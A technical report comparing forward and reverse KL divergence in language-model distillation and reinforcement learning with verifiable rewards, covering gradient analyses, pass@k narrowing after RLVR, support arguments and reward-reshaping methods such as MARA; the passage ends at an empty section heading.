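Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) formally compared the two divergences in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They studied how models learn from pairs of answers in which people prefer one, and they emphasised the opposite effect, that reverse KL can move probability faster than forward KL. They analysed one gradient step on a categorical distribution, meaning a choice among separate options, and proved three results.

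Their result on speed concerns two answers that the student gives equally often, with probability s, although the target prefers one of them. Call the target probabilities t₁ and t₂, with t₁ the larger. From their update formulas, a step with learning rate η widens the log ratio between the answers by η(t₁ − t₂) under forward KL and by η · s · log(t₁/t₂) under reverse KL. Reverse KL is therefore faster only if

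s > (t₁ − t₂) / log(t₁/t₂)

With targets of 0.5 and 0.001, the threshold is about 0.08. If the student gives each answer 20% of the time, reverse KL separates them about 2.5 times as fast as forward KL. If it gives each answer one time in a million, reverse KL is about 80,000 times slower. The theorem of Tajwar and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because it requires s to be above some positive constant. It therefore doesn't cover very rare answers and isn't evidence that reverse KL finds them quickly.

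They also describe mode-seeking in a student that could match the target exactly. Suppose the target gives two answers 40% each, while the student gives them 10% and 0.1%, and in both cases a third answer takes the rest. Forward KL pushes the two answers' logits up by 0.30 and 0.40, so the rarer answer gets a slightly larger push. Reverse KL pushes them up by 0.26 and 0.007. At convergence the student would give both equally often, but if training with reverse KL stops early, it will have learned mainly the one that started at 10%.

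Reverse KL is also better at removing answers the student gives too often. If the student gives an answer half the time and the target gives it once in a million, the downward push on that answer is 0.5 under forward KL and about 3.5 under reverse KL, assuming the student gives its other answers in the same relative proportions as the target.

Tajwar and colleagues found in experiments that sampling from the student helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model, which seems to contradict the one-in-a-million example. But in one set of tests, the reward rose steadily as answers got shorter, so the student could reach very short answers by way of moderately short ones. A reward of 0 or 1 gives no credit for such partial progress.

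Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a target that the student can represent and an independent logit for every option. Piskorz and colleagues later relaxed the last assumption by extending the two KL gradients to the parameters of a network, where each token's logit depends on shared weights. They point out that the forward-KL gradient on a logit always lies between −1 and 1, while the reverse-KL gradient can be arbitrarily large when the student assigns high probability to a token that is extremely unlikely under the teacher. Reverse KL can therefore produce too small a gradient on one token and a gradient large enough to destabilise training on another.

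### Rare answers made of common steps

A language model has a logit for each possible next token, not for each whole answer. Suppose the rare answer has 20 tokens and the student gives each a probability of one half, so the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. If the teacher gives this answer half the time, with equal probabilities at every step, it gives each token a probability of about 0.966. With only two possible tokens per step, the gradient on the right token's logit has size 0.47 under forward KL and 0.84 under reverse KL. Reverse KL now has the stronger gradient, even though the answer is as rare as before.

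In on-policy distillation, the student gets this feedback at the first token from the start of training. It seldom reaches later positions on the right path at first, but reaches them more often as its early steps improve. The vanishing gradient is a much bigger problem when the answer depends on a single token the student almost never produces, such as a name it hasn't learned, than when the student has to combine steps to which it already assigns reasonable probability.

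RLVR benefits less from this, since it usually gives one reward for the whole answer. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies the difference in a simplified language model, with fixed features and a single set of trainable weights for all prompts. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of rewards needed to learn it grows roughly as 1/α. For prompts where the base model is little better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If a checker verifies each token as the model writes it, the number grows only in proportion to the length. For an answer of 20 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely options, finding the correct answer takes about a million complete attempts with a final reward, but only about 40 single-token attempts with a reward at each step.

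On-policy sampling can eventually learn an answer the student almost never gives, though it may take a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) describes a decision tree with four successive choices among four actions. At each choice, the best action starts with a probability of about 7% and each of the other three with about 31%, so the chance of making all four best choices is about 1 in 42,000. Training stayed on a plateau for about seven million iterations, then reached the optimal policy.

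Training on one prompt can also make a rare answer to another prompt more likely, because the model uses the same parameters for both. In Tang and Yang's experiments, student models could calculate chains of operations but almost never branching trees. After reverse-KL distillation on some tree shapes, they solved on average 79% of trees whose shapes had not occurred in training, compared with less than 1% for control students whose teacher lacked the skill.

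Distillation on easier problems can similarly prepare a student for RLVR. Piskorz and colleagues distilled students on a simple version of Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and then applied RLVR to a harder version with four numbers. Some students started near 0% on the harder puzzles, improved steadily and finished with the highest scores. A student that averages near 0% can still solve a few puzzles, and each success can make similar solutions more likely on other puzzles.

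### Does RLVR stay within the base model's support?

The support of a distribution is the set of answers with a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that RLVR can't leave the base model's support, because training never samples, and so never reinforces, a correct answer to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. A corollary states that, as k goes to infinity, the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

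But a softmax never produces an exact zero. Unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, the theorem therefore excludes no answers, and both sides of the corollary equal one for every problem that has a correct answer. Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros rarely occur, and instead use "empirical support", the set of correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold such as 0.0001. In practice, an answer "outside the support" is one too rare to be sampled, and which answers are too rare depends on the number of samples.

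Their second theorem bounds the probability that an answer below the threshold can have after an update. In this report's notation, and without added exploration, the bound is

exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ))

where τ is a small tail threshold and δ is the greatest allowed KL divergence from the base model before the update. This is informative if the penalty is strong and the model has hardly moved. At β = 0.23, though, the exponential is about 80, and the bound is below one only if δ is less than about 0.0001 nats. Raising a success rate from 10% to 90% takes at least 1.76 nats. For a run that achieves this, the theorem says only that a probability is smaller than some number above one.

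Applying a probability threshold to individual answers also works poorly for long solutions. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 95%, the whole solution has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³. The threshold would therefore exclude practically every long solution from the base model's empirical support, including those the model routinely generates. The total probability of all correct answers, on which pass@k depends, is a better measure.

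*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) restates the result more strongly, claiming that the trained model's empirical support is always contained in that of the base model and that standard RLVR is "fundamentally incapable" of expanding it. The tilted target contradicts this as a general claim. If a problem's only correct answer has a base probability of 0.00005, half the threshold, the target at β = 0.23 raises it to about 0.004, well above the threshold. Training may fail to get there because it never samples the answer, but the objective allows it. An appendix to *The Invisible Leash* makes the same point about reweighting, and adds that moving from the base model to the tilted target can't lower pass@k for any k. When pass@k does fall after RLVR, the cause must therefore be something other than this ideal optimum.

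The support argument reduces to a practical limit on search, which developers can shift. Lee and colleagues kept the reverse-KL penalty but multiplied the base model's probabilities by a guide function that favours uncertain or surprising continuations. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, try to prevent rare tokens from disappearing. They found that GRPO suppresses unlikely but useful words such as "wait" and "however", which often open a new line of reasoning. A general bonus for randomness also encouraged irrelevant words, and performance collapsed sooner. Their method discards the least likely tokens, renormalises the student's remaining probabilities, and uses the result as the target for a forward-KL penalty. This penalty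 applies only when the reinforcement-learning update is about to penalise a rare token that survived the filter, and it grows steeply as that token's probability approaches zero. With this method, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model stably for about 3,000 steps.

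## Does distillation raise the number of solvable problems while reinforcement learning lowers it?

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who in April 2025 compared a range of models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the RLVR-trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on school and competition problems, with a reward only for correct answers.

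With one sample per problem, the trained models beat their base models. As the number of samples, k, increased, the base models overtook them on all six test sets, typically when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two other models, known for strong results on AIME24 (the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition), led their base models by up to nearly 30 points at low k but also lost that lead as k increased. Results in programming and in mathematics problems with images followed the same pattern.

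After training, the models failed to solve some problems they had solved before. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about fifty programming tasks, the count fell from 23 to 20 after training, and only one of the 20 was new. These numbers are too small to prove much by themselves. The AIME24 result, four losses and no gains, would happen one time in 16 if gains and losses were equally likely.

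In a larger test, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
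| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The narrowing in this experiment mostly came late in training, after the model had made most of its gains on new problems. On the test problems, pass@1 rose 15 points in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only 3 more points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer test problems within 256 samples than it had before training. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, with GRPO stopped at 150 steps, three of the six finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on these problems.

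### How two average curves can cross

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training raises the success rate on the easy one from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers it on the hard one from 0.01 to 0.001.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easy problem | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Success rate, hard problem | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Mean pass@1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Mean pass@256 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

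At k = 1, the mean depends almost entirely on the easy problem, and the decline on the hard one lowers it by less than half a percentage point. At k = 256, both versions of the model almost always solve the easy problem, so the difference between them comes from the hard one, where pass@256 has dropped from 92% to 23%. The two curves cross between k = 4 and k = 5. With 5,000 samples, the trained model would still solve the hard problem more than 99% of the time.

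If we add a third problem, on which training raises the success rate from 0.0005 to 0.05, mean pass@256 rises from 0.68 to 0.74, even though performance on the hard problem falls exactly as much as before. An average can therefore hide both losses and gains on individual problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during ordinary RLVR runs, some problems that the base model had failed at 256 samples became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. The losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on. A fall in average pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. Yue and colleagues' lists of solved problems are better evidence on that point than their curves, but the lists cover far fewer problems.

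*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly distinguishes easy prompts from those at the edge of the model's ability. Concentrating probability helps on the easy prompts, but training needs to preserve entropy on the others, so a single entropy setting suits neither well.

### What changes after distillation

Yue and colleagues compared several models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek had trained one on long solutions written by its reasoning model R1, and another had been trained with RLVR. The distilled model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k they plotted. They concluded that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, while RLVR stays within what the base model can already do.

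The difference is large, but the comparison involves one student and one teacher, and the two kinds of training used different data. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) noticed in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* that the answers also differed in length. The evaluation code that Yue and colleagues released allowed 4,096 tokens, which lowered the scores of distilled models because they write long solutions. Matsutani and colleagues raised the limit to 16,000, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its RLVR-trained version cannot handle more than 4,096. The distilled model could therefore write almost four times as much in each attempt. Pass@k counts attempts regardless of length, so some of the distilled model's advantage may come from using more tokens per attempt.

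Matsutani and colleagues also examined the answers themselves. They used models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each in four versions: the base model, and the model after RLVR, after distillation from R1, and after distillation followed by RLVR. They sampled 256 answers from each version for every problem in three sets of competition mathematics, then separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Within each group, they clustered answers by how many short character sequences each pair shared. The number of clusters is their estimate of how many distinct trajectories, or routes to an answer, a model has.

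RLVR greatly reduced the number of distinct incorrect trajectories and also reduced the number of correct ones. Distillation added correct trajectories and left most of the incorrect ones in place. The pattern also appeared on a set of programming tasks and after SFT on a dataset with only one answer per problem. One exception was RLVR on Llama 3.1 8B, which increased the number of correct trajectories.

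Part of this result follows from the counting method. A model that answers a problem correctly 10 times in 256 can have at most 10 correct clusters. If training raises that to 200 correct answers, the number of clusters can grow even if the methods stay the same. This may explain some of the growth after distillation, and some of the fall in incorrect trajectories after RLVR, since there are fewer wrong answers to cluster. It can't explain why RLVR reduced the number of correct trajectories, because the model produced more correct answers but they fell into fewer clusters. The similarity measure compares wording, though, so fewer clusters could mean a more uniform style as well as fewer methods.

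Matsutani and colleagues split every answer into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings into 2,000 clusters, using the same clusters for all four versions of a model. Each cluster became a node in a graph, with a link wherever a sentence from one cluster followed a sentence from another. When they ranked the nodes by how often answers visited them, the frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. RLVR made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, meaning that answers relied heavily on a few steps. Distillation reduced the steepness to about a third, so answers used many steps more evenly. Both kinds of training increased the share of small loops in the graph, as one would expect if models learned to go back and check earlier steps.

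### Reinforcement learning beyond the starting model

Several newer experiments don't show the narrowing, or show it only under some conditions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 for some combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it for others, and the average was slightly below the base model's. A curriculum that accounted for the limits of the model's ability improved pass@256 more consistently.

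*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* shows that the choice of training problems can determine whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers pass@256. When updates used only problems the model had failed in all eight sampled answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates on problems with higher success rates could lower it, and the declines were larger at higher rates. This fits the two-problem example well, because further training on problems the model already solves brings little benefit and risks reducing its success on others.

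The result can also depend on the subject. *INFUSER* (2026), a self-training method tested on Qwen3-8B-Base, stayed above the base model up to k = 128 on four sets of mathematics problems. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, its curve crossed the base model's at k = 4.

*ProRL*, published by Liu, Diao and colleagues in 2025, trains for much longer and claims in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. According to Matsutani and colleagues, training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from R1 and continued for 2,500 steps, so the result is evidence about what reinforcement learning can add after distillation. Matsutani and colleagues included the ProRL model in their comparison and still report that RLVR reduced the number of distinct correct trajectories. The two claims are compatible, because a model can solve more problems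 while solving each in fewer ways.

#### New combinations of old skills

A model might also go beyond its starting point by combining skills it already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this with a task in which they controlled the available strategies. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In "evaluation" problems, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In "inversion" problems, it is given the operations and the result and must find the starting number. It can work forward through the operations, which suits evaluation, or backward from the end, which suits inversion.

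The researchers first ran SFT on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with solutions to problems of 2 to 5 steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture. They then applied GRPO with a KL penalty, using either problems of the same length or problems of 6 to 9 steps. The table shows accuracy with one sample on the longer problems.

| Solutions used in SFT | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
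|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that had seen both strategies learned to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. The backward-only model also improved on inversion, from 38.9% to 96.0%, but only after training on the longer problems. On evaluation it stayed at about 12%, hardly better than guessing among 11 symbols. Reinforcement learning made strategies from the SFT solutions work reliably on longer problems, but it never produced a strategy that was missing from those solutions.

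Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same limit when they chained problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. If the SFT data included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without chains in the SFT data, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. They note that this is in tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), in which Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately.

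Other results are mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Their average accuracy was 10 to 29 points higher than that of models trained on the original, separate problems. On *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, models trained with reinforcement learning on individual skills often scored above 69% on those skills but did not improve on problems combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

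These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies' base models, tasks and training problems probably differ in how often the samples include a correct combination. Lucky guesses also complicate the modulo-11 task. About one guess in eleven is right, so a model that never chains the parts correctly would still get some rewards, but they would teach it nothing about chaining.

#### Longer proofs

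Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, asked how far reinforcement learning can extend a single skill. They generated logic puzzles in which a model has to pick the one statement out of four that follows from a list of facts and rules. A puzzle's depth is the number of levels in the proof, and they could also make the logic richer by adding "and", "not", "or" and rules about all individuals. They trained mainly Qwen3-4B, with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty, and repeated parts of the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model.

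The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth. In the simplest logic the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. In the richest logic it was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much training. The trained models could also solve deeper puzzles than those in training, but at about three times the trained depth they did no better than guessing. In the richest logic with depths up to 8, training raised accuracy on the test puzzles from 34% to 90%.

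Guessing among four options can't produce 90%, so the model could clearly do something reliably that it couldn't do reliably before. But this result doesn't show whether the original model would have found a valid proof in some of a thousand attempts. The tests on other benchmarks don't answer that question either. After training at the greatest depth, average accuracy on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 49% to 60%. Pass@8 rose on seven of the eight, and on AIME24 the model solved 20 of 30 problems within eight samples instead of 12. But Yue and colleagues' curves usually crossed at more than eight samples, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

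Wang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation by running SFT on verified proofs of the same puzzles, with a matching number of training sequences. The SFT model scored 97% on the puzzles. On the eight outside benchmarks, its score fell from 49% to 24%, while the matched reinforcement learning run reached 56%. The proofs came from a search program rather than a stronger language model, and the SFT model learned to write short answers. Imitation alone therefore does not guarantee that a model will solve more problems.

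*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) gives a theoretical case that reverses the usual contrast. A model searches for a target in a graph with W branches, each passing through K pairs of points. L parallel links join the two points in a pair, but only one link joins each pair to the next. A model that wanders back from a dead end at random keeps crossing the same pair, because most of the links lead that way. Shortest paths contain no dead ends, so SFT on them doesn't teach the model to retreat, and the expected time to reach a target grows like W · L^K. RLVR with a penalty for long answers does teach it to retreat, and the time grows only like W · K. With 3 branches, 10 pairs and 5 links, these expressions give about 29 million and 30, ignoring constant factors.

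When Wei and Kim then used the RLVR model's solutions as SFT data, a base model also learned to retreat. Whether imitation teaches the skill therefore depends on whether the examples contain it. But the base model in this theory already retreats occasionally, so RLVR strengthens an existing behaviour.

#### Larger models

Most of the experiments above used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve expanded, and a much longer "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. The trillion-parameter model also learned from fewer samples and scored higher than a 104-billion-parameter version.

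This sequence resembles the early gains and later losses in the smaller experiments, except that Tang and colleagues describe the later phase as refinement within a fixed boundary. Their procedure also differed from those experiments. They used an update rule that keeps a gradient for every sampled token, because step-by-step reasoning has a very low probability in the base model. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, they also went back to the base model and ran SFT on the trained model's own shortened solutions. These changes could matter, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from size.

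### Problems with counting solved problems

Guessing distorts pass@k most on multiple-choice tests. In Wang and colleagues' results, pass@8 on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, fell from 76% to 72% after training even though average accuracy rose. Eight random guesses would include the right option 90% of the time. A consistent model can score lower than that because it repeats the same wrong choice. *INFUSER* therefore leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, on the grounds that higher values give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the right answer. That limit reduces the effect of guessing, but it would also hide any crossing at k = 100.

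Checking the reasoning would be better, but it is hard to do at scale. For AIME24, Yue and colleagues first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. They then checked the reasoning on the hardest of these that each model had answered. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RLVR-trained model had one for four of six. This makes it unlikely that lucky guesses explain most of the base model's advantage, although a dozen problems are too few to settle the matter.

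Wen and colleagues proposed an automatic version, CoT-Pass@k, in which another language model must approve the reasoning before a correct answer counts. They argue that RLVR does extend a model's reasoning. But *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into solutions and found that the judges' approval rates barely changed. For two of the judges, approval depended most on whether the final answer agreed with the text before it. The judge used in the original work passed most wrong answers, too. CoT-Pass@k therefore can't yet reliably separate reasoning from luck. Formal tasks allow a stricter check. In Wang and colleagues' puzzles, a theorem prover confirmed 94.6% of the statements in the trained model's correct answers.

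The sampling settings can also exaggerate a loss. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and with top-p = 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. Suppose a solution depends on a token that the base model gives a 20% probability, with a single alternative at 80%. Temperature 0.6 reduces the 20% to 9%, and the token stays available. If training lowers the original probability to 10%, the temperature reduces it to 2.5% and top-p discards the token, so the evaluation never samples it even though training only halved its probability.

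Yue and colleagues partly tested for this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. The settings may therefore contribute to the measured narrowing without being its main cause.

Chance affects the pass@k curves most at the largest k. Yue and colleagues drew only that many samples per problem, so at that k each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. If a problem's true success rate is 0.001, 1,024 samples will include a correct answer 64% of the time. The same unchanged model, tested twice, would solve such a problem the first time but not the second 23% of the time. These errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of problems, but on AIME24 a single problem changes the score by more than 3 points. Dragoi and colleagues add that some benchmark problems may have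 been in the base model's pretraining data. If so, a high pass@k could partly reflect memory.

### What an explanation has to account for

Yue and colleagues' main GRPO run narrowed without a KL penalty, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on that penalty. Adding a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Low entropy doesn't fully explain the narrowing either, since the trained model still trailed the base model when its entropy was the same.

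The explanation must also account for cases where the same kind of objective gives different results. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@128, although the 32-answer run was shorter and had not converged. Training only on problems the model usually fails can raise pass@256, and training on those it usually solves can lower it. The number of answers sampled and the choice of problems both affect which successes and failures the model learns from.

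Distillation from R1 raised pass@k at every k, while SFT on search-generated proofs halved average accuracy on other benchmarks. Both minimise a forward KL, so the difference must come from something other than the direction of the KL, such as the content of the examples or how much they differ from what the student would write.

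## Does reverse KL cause the narrowing seen after reinforcement learning?

Several research groups think reverse KL contributes to the narrowing, but they point to different parts of the training objective. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies the usual penalty, KL(q ‖ b), as a primary cause of the fall in pass@k. It argues that reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the student converges on one likely solution and drops the others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing to reward maximisation. It interprets reward maximisation as minimising reverse KL to a target that puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, so training keeps reinforcing the first good answer the student finds. Lee and colleagues designed SAGE because they think the ordinary penalty can concentrate training on strategies that are already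 likely under the base model.

Mode-seeking alone is not enough to support these arguments. KL(q ‖ b) is lowest when the student equals the base model, so the penalty by itself doesn't push the student to drop any answers, and a stronger penalty brings the ideal student closer to the base model. In the argument in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, the direction of the KL doesn't matter, because a target with all its probability on one answer would produce the same collapse under forward KL. The argument also fails for 0/1 rewards, because many correct answers then tie for the highest reward and the target it describes would spread its probability evenly over all of them.

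### A target can be narrow by itself

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a student would look like if training succeeded perfectly. With a reverse-KL penalty it would match the tilted target p_β, which is the base distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). The normalising constant cancels when we compare two answers:

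log [ p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) ] = log [ b(y₁) / b(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β

For example, the student solves a quadratic equation correctly by factoring 9% of the time and by the general formula 1% of the time. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so the last term is zero. Weakening the penalty removes wrong answers, but the ratio of factoring to the general formula stays at 9:1 for every β.

Unequal rewards have a much stronger effect. Suppose the base model gives two good answers equally often, but one gets a reward 0.1 higher, perhaps because the other incurs a small length penalty. At β = 0.01, the target makes the higher-reward answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is about 10⁴³. A student that matched this target would almost always give the higher-reward answer, whether it was trained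 with forward or reverse KL.

If the answer with the higher reward is also the rarer one, the two terms of the formula favor different answers, and β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a toy example with two answers, whose rewards were 0.75 and 1.0 and whose base log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The formula predicts that the preference flips at a β of about 0.13. In their simulations, it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

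For RLVR with 0/1 rewards, however, the argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The tilted target for the quadratic equation at β = 0.23 gives factoring 81% and the formula 9%. It arguably fails that test, but so did the base model, and both methods are nine times as likely as they were in the base model. The shape of the target can therefore explain why reinforcement learning doesn't even out a base model's preferences, but not why correct answers disappear. When good answers earn different rewards, as with human preferences or style bonuses, the target itself can eliminate some of them.

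### A forward-KL penalty is not forward KL to the target

An obvious remedy is to turn the penalty around and subtract β · KL(b ‖ q) from the reward, which some GRPO code does by accident. If every answer has its own logit, the gradient of this objective with respect to the logit of y is

q(y) · [ r(y) − r̄ ] + β · [ b(y) − q(y) ]

where r̄ is the student's mean reward. The second term is a forward-KL gradient, but its target is the base model, including all the base model's wrong answers. The first term still contains the factor q(y), so the reward barely pushes up a very rare correct answer, and the penalty pulls it up only as far as its old probability. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary rewards, this gradient is not that of forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising forward KL to the tilted target would instead mean SFT on samples from it, which the model's own correct answers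 approximate.

GRPO's swapped penalty leads to the ideal student, which gives each answer y the probability β · b(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is larger than the highest reward. For two equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, this gives about 95% and 5%, a ratio of 20:1, compared with 22,000:1 under reverse KL. The forward-KL penalty therefore narrows the distribution much less here, but it doesn't preserve variety when reward gaps are large compared with β. All the answers whose rewards are at least Δ below the highest have a combined probability of less than β/Δ. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is less than 1%.

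*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward-KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with each reward r replaced by −β · log(λ − r), plus a constant. A 0/1 reward takes only two values, so replacing them is equivalent to changing β. If the base model is correct 10% of the time, a forward-KL penalty with β = 0.1 has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with β of about 0.22. If it is correct 1% of the time, the equivalent β is about 0.15, so the forward-KL penalty is relatively weaker on hard problems.

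### Changing the target and keeping the divergence

If the target is at fault, changing it should restore variety without any change of direction. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the good answers in a batch, the program picks the one that the base model finds most likely, the anchor z, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · [ log b(z) − log b(y) ]

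The bonus exactly offsets the differences in the base model's probabilities for good answers, so all good answers have the same probability in the new target. In the quadratic example at β = 0.23, the reward for using the formula would be about 1.5 instead of 1. The target would then give each method a probability of 47% and wrong answers 6%.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B to generate either 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, at strengths from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up giving only one number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still used the correct format. MARA increased variety with either forward or reverse KL. Without it, runs with a forward-KL penalty lost variety much as those with reverse KL did.

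The theory doesn't fully explain these runs. Most of those that collapsed settled on 1, the answer the base model was more likely to give, but some settled on the less likely answer. A target that keeps the base model's proportions can't make the less likely answer the only one, so something in the training process must have moved those runs away from their target.

The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests and scored it with a reward model not used in training. GRPO scored 1.32, MARA with reverse KL scored 1.45, and MARA with forward KL scored 1.60. They produced an average of 3.96, 4.14 and 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version was clearly more varied than GRPO. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average than an established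 method, with similar structural variety. None of these tests measured pass@k.

MARA could be harder to use on long solutions, because it equalises the probabilities of texts rather than of methods. Two correct solutions of several hundred tokens can easily differ by 100 nats in log b(y). At β = 0.01, that difference gives the less likely text an extra point of reward, even if it is less likely only because it is oddly worded.

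### Why would a solvable problem be lost?

With 0/1 rewards, a student that reached the tilted target would have a pass@k at least as high as its base model's. If pass@k falls, training did not reach that target, which can happen for several reasons.

#### A model that cannot represent the target

Dymetman considers a student that cannot match the target. When β is small, any gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for moving away from the base model. A language model can easily learn to produce one correct answer by memorising its tokens, but reproducing all the correct answers in the right proportions is much harder. If the student can't be both accurate and varied, the objective favours accuracy.

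In a toy model, the student writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last digits agree. The student chooses each next digit based only on the previous one, so it can't compare the last digit with the first. At β = 0.2, the trained student gives 000, 111 or 222 about 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives 000 alone 97% of the time. The other six correct sequences make up about 49% of the base model's correct answers, but the trained student rarely produces them at either value of β.

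Dymetman then found the best student of the same kind for forward KL to the base model conditioned on correctness. Its answers stayed varied, but only 39% were correct, compared with 35% for the base model. So when a student can't match its target, the direction of the KL makes a large difference, and neither result is attractive. The narrow student would still do better on pass@k, because it gets this one problem right more than 99% of the time at the smallest values of β. This kind of collapse reduces the number of problems solved only if the model's limits also force it to do worse on some problems to do better on others.

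The student can collapse even when it can represent the target. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a student that could see the whole sequence, and it still collapsed at small β when trained with exact gradients. Starting from a student trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depends on the path training takes as well as on its ideal endpoint.

#### Common answers grow faster

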